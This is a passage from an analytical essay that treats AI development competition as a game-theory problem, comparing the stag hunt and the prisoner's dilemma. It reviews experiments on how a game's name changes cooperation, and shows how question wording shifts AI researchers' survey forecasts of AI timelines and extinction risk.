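People can also mislabel a game. If two developers are in a stag hunt but their advisers call it a prisoner's dilemma, they may not seek the assurances that would let both restrain. In an actual prisoner's dilemma, assurances wouldn't be enough, and the developers would need something that changes the payoffs. A penalty of 2 for racing while the other restrains would cut the payoff for doing so from 5 to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

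Labels might also change what the players want. Suppose talk of winning leads A to care only about its lead over B, an extreme form of zero-sum thinking. In the stag hunt, A's lead is 3 if it races alone, −3 if it restrains alone, and zero if both do the same. Racing is then better for A whatever B does. So it matters whether labels change people's goals or their beliefs about each other.

### The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

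*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) tested how much a game's name affects play by giving people the same prisoner's dilemma under different names. In the first experiment, 48 male Stanford undergraduates played seven rounds for money, half under the name "Community Game" and half under the name "Wall Street Game". According to The Atlantic's *These 2 Words Will Make You More Selfish* (2013), 67% cooperated in the Community Game and 33% in the Wall Street Game.

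Before the game, resident assistants in the students' dormitories predicted how each man would play. Their predictions did not distinguish the men who cooperated from those who defected. The name the researchers had randomly assigned to the game therefore predicted a man's choice better than his reputation among people who knew him.

In the second experiment, the players were Israeli Air Force trainees, and their instructors made the predictions. The game differed only in that it lasted five rounds and had Hebrew names, the "Bursa Game" (after the stock exchange) and the "Kommuna Game". According to a summary of Liberman and colleagues' paper, first-round cooperation in both experiments was at least 30 to 40 percentage points higher under the communal name. Cooperation fell in later rounds but stayed higher under that name. The instructors' predictions also failed. Even when the researchers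 drew attention to the two names, the people making predictions changed their estimates by only 15 to 20 points.

The Stanford experiment had only 24 men under each name, so its 34-point gap is compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 7 to about 60 points. The Israeli result makes chance an unlikely explanation for the effect, but it doesn't make the estimate of its size precise.

A name may matter even in a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings more money whatever the other player does, possibly because many people dislike exploiting someone who has cooperated. If that dislike lowers the value of defecting alone from 5 to 3 for a player, a prisoner's dilemma in money becomes a stag hunt in what the player actually cares about. The two-thirds threshold then applies, and a friendlier name could raise the player's confidence in the other above it. When the game is repeated, even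 selfish players have a reason to care about the other's intentions, since cooperating early may bring cooperation in return.

Another explanation is that the word "community" simply makes people want to cooperate. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012) designed an experiment to separate the two explanations in *Social framing effects*. They called the game either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", described everything else neutrally, and again found more cooperation under the first name. When players moved one after the other, the difference disappeared.

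*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) explains that a label that changes players' preferences should work whether they move together or in turn. A label that only changes their beliefs about each other should have little effect when they move in turn, because the second player sees the first player's move and the first player can predict the reply more easily. In the stag hunt above, a second player who sees restraint gets 4 by restraining and 3 by racing, so the first player can restrain and expect the same in return.

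Ellingsen and colleagues also tried a version in which only one of the two players controlled her own move, and the label made no difference there either. *Do people care about context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) had found a similar result in dictator games, in which one person decides how to share money and the other has no say. If the word "community" made people more generous, it should have done so in these games too.

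### How well the label effect has held up

Later experiments have given mixed results. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) describes a repeated game in which some players moved first and others followed. Average contributions were significantly higher when the game was called "Wall Street", the opposite of the Stanford result. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected others to do and what they thought others expected of them.

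Bernold and colleagues used public goods games, in which players choose how much to put into a pot that benefits the whole group. They measured each player's concern for others separately from the player's beliefs about what others would contribute. The labels had mixed effects, but both measures predicted contributions. This suggests that beliefs don't fully explain cooperation, even if they explain most of the labels' effects. Reported beliefs are also imperfect evidence, because someone who has decided to keep their money may say they expect others to do the same.

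Some of the variation may come from the participants. In *The Janus Face of Cooperation*, Walkowitz and Goerg (2007) described a prisoner's dilemma by either the benefits players could give each other or the harm they could do. Palestinian participants cooperated substantially more under the positive description, while Israeli participants showed no difference. The descriptions covered more than the game's name, so this isn't a direct replication, but it suggests that a frame that affects one group may not affect another.

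In 1974 Eiser and Bhavnani tested labels closer to diplomacy. They found more cooperation when participants heard that the game represented "international negotiations" than when they heard it represented "economic bargaining", according to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*. The word "negotiations" presumably made participants expect some give and take. The result does not show that "AI negotiations" would have the same effect on people who have watched real negotiations fail.

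The experiments support the claim that a name can change how much people cooperate by changing what they expect of each other. They give much less support to any particular estimate of the effect's size. The reversal under "Wall Street" also means that a speaker can't be sure whether a competitive label will raise or lower cooperation.

### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model an AI race but not the effect of calling it a race. They assume that n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

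A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If one team succeeds, each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs a small cut in safety, ε, as follows. The cut raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster if it wins, and it wins one time in n, so the cost is ε/n. These balance when

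s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More rivals or more enmity therefore means less safety. A higher µ means more safety, because skill then counts for more and skipping precautions for less.

Information about capabilities generally makes things worse. If every team knows every capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team, divided by e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, it chooses s = 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Working through their formulas with µ = 2 gives these chances of disaster:

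| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The units are invented, so only the comparisons are meaningful, and some of these change with µ and enmity (e). If both are low, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

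In this model, a race frame could raise the risk by increasing enmity (e). Someone persuaded that "whoever wins AI, wins" may come to see a rival's success as a near-disaster. With two fully informed teams, raising e from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk from 23% to 42%. No experiment has shown that race language changes enmity among AI developers by that much, so this is an inference about a possible mechanism.

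Armstrong and colleagues' result about information concerns knowledge of how capable a rival is, whereas developers in the stag hunt need confidence that a rival will show restraint. The two therefore need not conflict. Inspectors who could confirm that a company was keeping to a safety standard, without revealing how close it was to a breakthrough, would provide that confidence without most of the danger. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

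Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out much of what people propose to do about AI. No team can decide not to build. Teams also can't negotiate, punish cheating or respond to one another over time, although the paper suggests agreements as a way out of the equilibrium. The model assumes that all teams feel the same enmity and that one team's safety research doesn't help the others. It can show how competition might erode safety, but not whether stopping would be in anyone's interest.

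### Which game is AI development?

There are serious arguments for reading the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two people who think restraint is unstable. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might never catch up, so the temptation to break an agreement and race to superintelligence would be too great. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence is a bad comparison because a country can keep nuclear weapons for retaliation, but a country that has held back on AI has nothing to retaliate with once its rival succeeds.

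Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, give the argument a mathematical form. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to do so gets F and the other gets S. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. If only one accelerates, the cautious country has a chance x of arriving first, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

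(0.5 − x) × (F − S) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other doesn't. If F is 100, S is 20 and x is 20%, accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the loss from the added danger is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, the game becomes a coordination game like the stag hunt, and mutual caution is as stable as mutual acceleration.

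The strongest case for treating AI competition between countries as a prisoner's dilemma is that being first is worth a great deal, speed strongly affects who is first, and going faster adds only modestly to the danger. Under these conditions, each country could prefer that both go slowly and still be better off accelerating, even if neither is reckless or malicious.

Repeated decisions can sustain cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas, because a country that cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. AGI would end the game, so the threat of punishment deters cheating only while AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger" agreement, under which any acceleration leads both countries to accelerate permanently. Suppose the figures above still apply, with a loss of 10 from danger, and that in each round without AGI, mutual caution yields 1 more than mutual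 acceleration, while accelerating alone yields 2 more. Cooperation is then worthwhile under their formula if the chance of AGI arriving is 10% per round, but not if it is 50%. A government that believes AGI is close therefore has less reason to trust an agreement that relies on later punishment.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, disputes the starting point. In her version of a classic arms race, building costs 1 and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. She then adds a chance that building destroys what both players have, a loss of 10 each. Her assumptions give the following payoffs to one player:

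| Chance that building is disastrous | Neither builds | You build alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

With Grace's numbers, AI development is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45%. Between 45% and 90%, it is a stag hunt, in which each player wants to do what the other does. At 100%, there is no reason to build even if the rival does. Grace stresses that the numbers are made up. Her point is that AI development isn't obviously an arms race, so people shouldn't assume that going faster is in their interest.

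Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival has somewhat worse aims and puts everything into speed, and half of any safety work also benefits the rival. In the model, the player does best by putting everything into safety, even though these conditions seem to favor racing. Doing so gives up a 50% chance of finishing first but brings the rival halfway to full safety. The case for racing would be stronger if safety work didn't carry over to the rival, or if the rival ignored it.

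*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the dispute to a ratio. If W is the value of winning and D is the size of the loss from an AI disaster, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of disaster exceeds

W / (W + D)

The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement should be feasible as far as game theory is concerned.

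In the same model, however, if the probability of disaster is just above the threshold, each side must be almost certain that the other will hold back. When disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good and has a 12% probability, restraint is the better choice only if the other side is more than 81% likely to hold back. If disaster has a 20% probability, the required likelihood falls to 44%. Aschenbrenner's worry about a sudden dash for superintelligence is therefore a reason to demand very good verification even in a stag hunt. Calling the situation a stag hunt could make an agreement sound easier than it is.

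The two sides also compare racing with different alternatives. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives even if both countries are cautious, while in the essay's model nothing happens if neither builds. An official who thinks someone will build superintelligence anyway has to choose between safer and riskier routes to it, and may reasonably find Abraham and colleagues' model more useful. The essay's model suits a proposal not to build it at all.

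The analysis also depends on how much danger a country adds by racing when its rival is already racing. Abraham and colleagues assume it adds none, because one racing country is enough to create the full danger. They accept that the game would change if two racing countries made catastrophe more likely than one. The payoffs may also vary between decision makers. A commenter on the essay notes that the head of an AI company might hope fast progress will save them from dying of old age, a private benefit that could outweigh a risk they would otherwise refuse.

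The two players can also be in different games. Suppose developer B expects a payoff of 5 for racing alone, because it thinks disaster is unlikely, while A expects only 3. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, A should race too, since it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Persuading American officials that AI is dangerous would then do little for cooperation unless Chinese officials also believed it and each side knew the other did.

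The fact that companies are racing doesn't settle which game they are in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace compares this inference to seeing chess champions play aggressively and concluding that they must be in a tournament. Both players racing is an equilibrium in a stag hunt as well as in a prisoner's dilemma, so the behaviour is consistent with either. Grace suspects, though she has not measured it, that the idea of a race is "stickier" than the alternatives even when the incentives don't fit it.

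### From student games to states and companies

The most obvious objection to applying the label experiments to AI is that the players had little to lose. Larger stakes don't seem to eliminate cooperation. *A Public Dilemma* analyses a television game show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for large sums and cooperated 40% of the time. But the contestants all played the same show, so the result doesn't show whether a label would still affect cooperation at those stakes.

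Experience may weaken a frame's initial effect. Bornstein, Winter and Goren, in *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, compared an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with an equivalent game between teams. Players initially cooperated more in the team version, where cooperating meant contributing to their own side. Over 40 rounds the difference disappeared, apparently because players learned how the game worked. The two games differed in social setting and not just in name, so the study is only indirect evidence about labels. Diplomats and company executives have plenty of experience of bargaining, but nobody has repeated experience of developing superintelligence.

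Seeing the other player's move before choosing may matter more than stakes or experience. Ghidoni and Suetens found that letting players move in turn, rather than simultaneously, raised cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by around 40 percentage points when the incentive to cooperate was intermediate, but made little difference when it was very weak or very strong. Together with Ellingsen and colleagues' result, this suggests that labels should matter most for work that rivals can't see, such as secret training runs, and less for steps that one side can check before taking its own. An agreement might therefore work better if it proceeds in small, visible stages than if it relies on a friendlier name. This is an inference from laboratory experiments in which people could observe each other's moves perfectly.

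States and companies are also not single players. A president may hear one adviser describe AI as a race and another describe it as a shared danger, and then has to deal with legislators, companies and voters who have heard other descriptions. Participants in an experiment get one name for the situation from a researcher and almost no other information about it, so their expectations are probably much easier to change than those of an intelligence agency with years of evidence about a rival. But that evidence may not reveal much about how the rival would behave under an agreement that has never existed.

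The experiments also give both players the same label. It can coordinate them partly because each can suppose that the other has heard "Community Game" and drawn the same conclusion. Governments have no researcher to announce a name to both sides. If American officials came to see AI as a common effort while Chinese officials still saw a race, the Americans would wrongly expect restraint from China and show restraint alone, for a payoff of 0 in the stag hunt.

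## Surveys that ask about AI risk and timelines in different words

An official who wants to know which game the US and China are playing needs some idea of how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster and how soon it could arrive. Surveys of AI researchers provide estimates of both, but the answers depend on how the questions are worded. A change in wording sometimes shifts the estimated arrival date by decades.

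The most useful surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, who also wrote the essays on arms races discussed above. It has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017.

### How the surveys split their respondents

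Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the third survey in October 2023 and reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They received answers from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those they contacted. They expected wording to matter, so they gave randomly chosen groups different versions of many questions.

Half of the respondents answered every question about when AI would reach a milestone in a fixed-probabilities format, which asked how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half answered in a fixed-years format, which usually asked how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts also divided respondents by subject, with 1,714 forecasting when AI could do all human tasks and 774 forecasting when it could do all human occupations.

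Because chance decided who got which version, a large difference between two groups' answers is almost certainly due to something in the questions.

Either format gives three points for each person, each made up of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points (a gamma distribution, which can be steep or drawn out) and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

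Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i gives to the milestone arriving within t years, and N is the number of people. The published date is the year in which the average, F(t), reaches 50%. With both question formats combined, the 2023 respondents gave a 50% chance that AI could do all tasks by 2047 and a 10% chance that it could do so by 2027. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between wordings are less out of date.

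### Fixing the probability or fixing the year

Suppose a researcher believes that AI has a 10% chance of mastering every task within 10 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. She would answer 10, 20 and 50 years in the fixed-probabilities version and 10%, 50% and 90% in the fixed-years version. Both sets of answers describe the same three points, so the format should make no difference.

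Expert survey respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of AI being able to do all tasks 17 years away, or roughly 2040. The forecast was 34 years, or roughly 2057, among respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. The fixed-years version had also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. This is the closest thing to an equivalence frame in the expert surveys, since both versions defined the milestone the same way.

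Grace and colleagues don't know whether asking for a year or asking for a probability produces more accurate forecasts, and they give the two formats equal weight. Anchoring is one possible cause of the difference in answers. A respondent asked to name the year by which a milestone has a 90% chance of arriving may take the question as a hint that it is nearly certain to arrive, while one asked for the probability within 10 years may think 10 years is soon and give a low probability.

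Doubt about whether AI will ever reach the milestone could also affect answers. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI never masters every task can easily express that in the fixed-years version by giving low probabilities even for 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they have no truthful year to give for 90%, so they might write an enormous number or answer only for the case in which AI does master every task.

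The curve fitting could then widen the gap, so some of the 17-year difference may not reflect respondents' beliefs. If a respondent gives only a 40% chance within 50 years, the 50% date has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve. The curve also has to approach 100% eventually, whatever the respondent thinks. Nobody has established how much each of these causes contributes.

Whatever the cause, the choice of format made more difference in this survey than either the year it was run or where respondents had studied. The combined forecast moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues presented as a substantial shift. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected AI to master all tasks 11 years earlier than those from other regions. Someone who compared a fixed-years survey from one year with a fixed-probabilities survey from the next could report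 a dramatic change of opinion that had not happened.

AI Impacts used both question formats in 2022 and 2023, so the choice of format does not explain why the forecast became shorter between those years. Even the format that produced the later date in 2023 gave a forecast of 34 years, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

### Tasks and occupations

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations is much bigger. Grace and colleagues define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both definitions, they told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what would be feasible, not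 what people would adopt.

In all four surveys, respondents expected full automation decades after high-level machine intelligence. Full automation should come no later, because an occupation seems to be either a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

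| Survey | Respondents | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The gap between tasks and occupations persisted but was smaller than in any earlier survey. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts still finds the size of the gap unclear and thinks differences in definition and wording may account for part of it.

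In 2024, Grace and colleagues considered several explanations for the gap. It is a framing effect if the two milestones are the same event, but if respondents had good reason to treat them as different events, it resembles the welfare question, in which people gave different answers because they were thinking about different groups.

One explanation is that respondents don't think of an occupation as a set of tasks. They may picture a task as something narrow with a clear result, such as translating a document, and an occupation as including loose responsibilities that nobody would list as tasks. A lawyer's job, for example, includes deciding which problems are worth a client's money. If respondents think this way, both answers can be sincere, and a later date for occupations is reasonable.

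A related possibility is that respondents think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". The gap would then measure how far they expect robots to lag behind software. Their answers would again be consistent, but AI Impacts would not have asked the question it meant to ask.

Grace and colleagues also suspect that some respondents answered about adoption despite an instruction not to. "Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy in which machines have taken over the work. Laws, unions and customers could delay adoption for decades after machines became capable of doing it.

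The question about tasks also included the assumption, missing from the question about occupations, that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for occupations. But this would explain most of the gap only if many respondents thought a very long disruption was likely and also noticed that they hadn't been told to rule it out when asked about occupations. That seems unlikely for people working through a long questionnaire.

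The order of the questions looks like a more promising explanation. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Computing and mathematical jobs were the most common type of answer, with 91 mentions. Respondents who have just estimated a date for a job they consider very hard to automate will find it hard to give an early date for all jobs.

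People who forecast all tasks had instead started by considering four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a convincing new song in the style of a famous artist. Most tasks on the list had forecasts within ten years. If people judge "every task" or "every occupation" by the examples they have just seen, the two groups would have had very different examples in mind. This would be a true framing effect, and one could check for it because AI Impacts chose each person's tasks at random. If examples matter, people who happened to get difficult tasks should have given later dates for all tasks.

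The later journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) has a shorter list of possible explanations, which keeps the order of the questions, the missing assumption about disruption, and the possibility that respondents see tasks and occupations as less closely connected. It also adds a comparison with respondents' estimates of what share of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations.

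This is a weak reason to take the earlier date more seriously. A typical area of AI should reach human level before the slowest one does, so the 19-year figure should be earlier than a forecast for all areas. The figure also doesn't account for progress speeding up or slowing down.

The gap has already caused confusion outside AI Impacts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites it as a framing effect of more than 69 years, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That is a much easier milestone than the survey's, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. If the survey had used the easier definition, a long gap before full automation would be no surprise, and there would be little reason to call it a framing effect.

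### Four ways to ask about extinction

AI Impacts also varied its questions about catastrophe, and these answers were much closer together. Each respondent got one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In a more general question, respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The 2023 results were as follows.

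| Outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or a similar loss of power | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Machine intelligence has an "extremely bad" effect, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers to the three extinction questions mostly consistent, which is fair, since they differed less than the dates did. But losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second row should not be higher than the first, yet it was in both 2022 and 2023. The 2023 means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

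Support theory would predict something like this, because naming a specific route to disaster brings more evidence to mind. But the wording is also ambiguous, and some respondents may have estimated the chance of extinction if humans did lose control. The 100-year limit, by contrast, lowered the mean slightly, as it should, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

The median exaggerates the effect of the loss-of-control wording. The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the extinction questions. A median of 10% means at least half the answers were 10% or higher, so the 51.4% must belong to the loss-of-control question. People probably favour round numbers like 5% and 10%, in which case a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

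The same caution applies to changes over time. In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. A headline writer could truthfully report either that researchers' estimates had doubled or that they had risen by about two percentage points.

The "extremely bad" question has the same median as two of the others but a much lower mean. Its wording gives some reason to expect a higher mean, because it assumed that very capable AI would exist and "extremely bad" might cover more than extinction. However, it left out extinction caused by weaker AI, which could conceivably happen. A plausible explanation for the lower mean is that respondents had to divide 100% among several outcomes, since Fox and Clemen found that the probabilities people give depend on the categories they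 are offered. This is a guess, because the questions also differed in other ways.

Another test found no significant effect of wording. AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with an extra example, research on identifying and reducing bias in AI models. If people associate safety mainly with extinction, a reminder of more familiar harms might have changed their answers. Among 1,329 respondents, answers to the two versions differed by 0.03 standard deviations (p = 0.564). If the groups were of similar size, the data rule out an effect much above 0.14 standard deviations in either direction, which is about half the usual effect of attribute framing in Piñon and Gambara's review. Around 70% of respondents wanted safety research to have more priority.

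Wording affects some answers more than others. Adding one example to a long definition didn't change opinions about safety research, while different answer formats or preceding questions were associated with forecasts that differed by decades. Researchers probably had a view about safety research before the survey, but far fewer would have had a date in mind for the automation of every occupation.

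Open questions can also give a different impression of what researchers worry about. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, as their main concern in answer to an open question. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or more. The samples and methods differ, so comparing these results doesn't test the effect of wording. The results are also compatible, because people can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about something that is happening now. But a campaigner could cite the 3% as evidence that researchers aren't worried, or the 51% as evidence that they are.

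### A question that assumes everyone moves together

AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly about speed. Respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The question then added: "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." The answers in 2023 were:

| Rate of progress preferred | Share in 2023 |
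|---|---|
| Much faster than now | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster than now | 22.8% |
| Same as now | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower than now | 29.9% |
| Much slower than now | 4.8% |

Altogether, 34.7% preferred a slower rate and 38.4% a faster one. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the two groups were equal at 34%, and 29% preferred the current speed. The share that wanted a much slower rate had risen from 5% to 9%.

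The added sentence removes the coordination problem from the question. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma between developers A and B differed only in the payoff for racing alone. When a change in speed affects all projects equally, no developer can race or show restraint alone. Only mutual restraint and mutual racing remain, and each has the same payoff in both games. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would therefore give the same answer as one in a stag hunt, preferring to slow down if everyone else does too.

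The 34.7% therefore shows how many researchers would like a slowdown that had already been arranged. Someone could answer "somewhat slower" and still consistently oppose the US slowing down alone, or slowing down first and hoping that China followed. Quoting the figure as support for a national slowdown would ignore the assumption behind respondents' answers.

The clause also rules out fear of falling behind as the reason 38.4% preferred faster progress, since a faster rate would have left every project in the same relative position. These respondents presumably wanted the benefits of AI sooner, or thought that speed would make the outcome safer. An enforceable agreement with China would address the worry about losing a race, but not these reasons for wanting faster progress.

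The question is still reasonable because it isolates what people think about speed itself. Without the clause, their answers would also depend on their guesses about how rivals would react. A useful split-sample test would give some respondents the present wording and tell others that the change would affect only projects in their own country. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much support for slowing down depends on other countries slowing down as well.

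The answers also depend on a reference point that changes between surveys. "Current speed" meant the speed of late 2023 in one survey and of late 2024 in the next. If AI was advancing faster by the later survey, someone whose ideal pace hadn't changed could have moved from "current speed" to "somewhat slower". The rise in "much slower" answers might reflect a change in the pace people want, a change in the pace they were comparing it with, or both.

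### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The most extreme result comes from the general public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate a risk of extinction in two ways. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, with examples of rare events and their odds beside the question, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000.

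Accounts of the survey differ over whether these figures are for extinction from any cause or only from AI. Grace and colleagues, who cite the survey as a reason for caution about their own results, describe the respondents as college graduates and the estimates as risks from AI. The difference matters when comparing the public's 5% with the researchers' 5%, because the risk from all causes must be at least as large as the risk from AI. It matters less for judging the effect of the wording, if the institute asked about the same risk in both versions.

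The two versions differed in both the scale and the examples. To separate their effects, the institute would have needed four groups: percentages without examples, percentages with examples, odds without examples, and odds with examples. The institute published a comparison of the first and last. It shows that scale and examples together can have an enormous effect, but not how much each contributed.

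Asking for odds instead of a percentage, or giving examples of unlikely events, could plausibly have a large effect on estimates of extinction risk. On a percentage scale, 1% looks small, and few people would think to write 0.00001%. Someone who believes that extinction is very unlikely may therefore write 1% or 5% to mean just that. In odds, a very small probability takes no more effort to write than a moderately small one, because the respondent only has to write a bigger number. The examples may also act as anchors, since a respondent who has seen several events with tiny odds may place extinction among them.

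Examples may also help people by showing them what a very small probability means, so the 5% is not necessarily closer to their real opinion than the 1 in 15 million. But the examples included only rare events, so the lower figure may not be their real opinion either. Respondents shown the odds of common misfortunes might have given a figure between the two. Most people in the survey probably had no settled estimate before they were asked.

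Grace and colleagues think that something similar could affect AI researchers, though their experience with numbers might reduce it. They also point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, and conclude that further examples of risks would be unlikely to lower the answers radically. That argument is weak because people who already think the risk is high have more reason to think about it, so the pattern doesn't show how a sceptical researcher would respond to a list of rare events. Asking some respondents in the next survey for percentages and others for odds would be a better guide.

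### The dispute over three scenarios

The institute also surveys experts, and one of its questions to them led to a separate argument in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists. Portfolio notes that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, which makes the panel's forecasts relevant to arguments about pace.

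The disputed question offered three scenarios for the progress of AI. Critics charged that the scenarios anchored the experts' answers, and the institute's authors defended their work. The concern is reasonable for any question of this type. If even the slowest scenario describes a great deal of progress, an expert who expects less cannot express that opinion, and may also assume that informed people consider the middle scenario normal. Scenarios that all described modest progress would have the opposite problem.

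Settling the dispute would require a split-sample test in which some experts saw a slower set of scenarios and others a faster one. If the forecasts followed the scenarios, the critics would be right. If experts who saw the slower set moved their answers to its fastest option, the scenarios would have done little to distort the forecasts.

An early account of the results also contained an error unrelated to anchoring. The experts had predicted vote shares, meaning the percentage of people who would later pick each scenario as the best match. The account treated these percentages as the probability that each scenario would come true, and a correction followed.

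A predicted vote share can be very different from a probability. Suppose an expert is sure that 25% of voters will choose the fastest scenario and 75% will choose a slower one. Her predicted vote share for the fastest scenario is 25%, but she may think there is almost no chance that it will happen, or that most voters will say it has. Anyone who read her answer as a probability would wrongly conclude that she sees a one in four chance of extremely rapid progress. The survey's question to the experts was clear enough, but the wording used to report their answers misled people.

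### What the numbers imply for an agreement

The threshold in the philosophy teacher's essay, W / (W + D), gives one way to see how much these differences matter. Turned round, it shows how bad a disaster (D) must be, compared with the value of winning (W), for mutual restraint to become stable at a given probability of disaster, p:

D / W > (1 − p) / p

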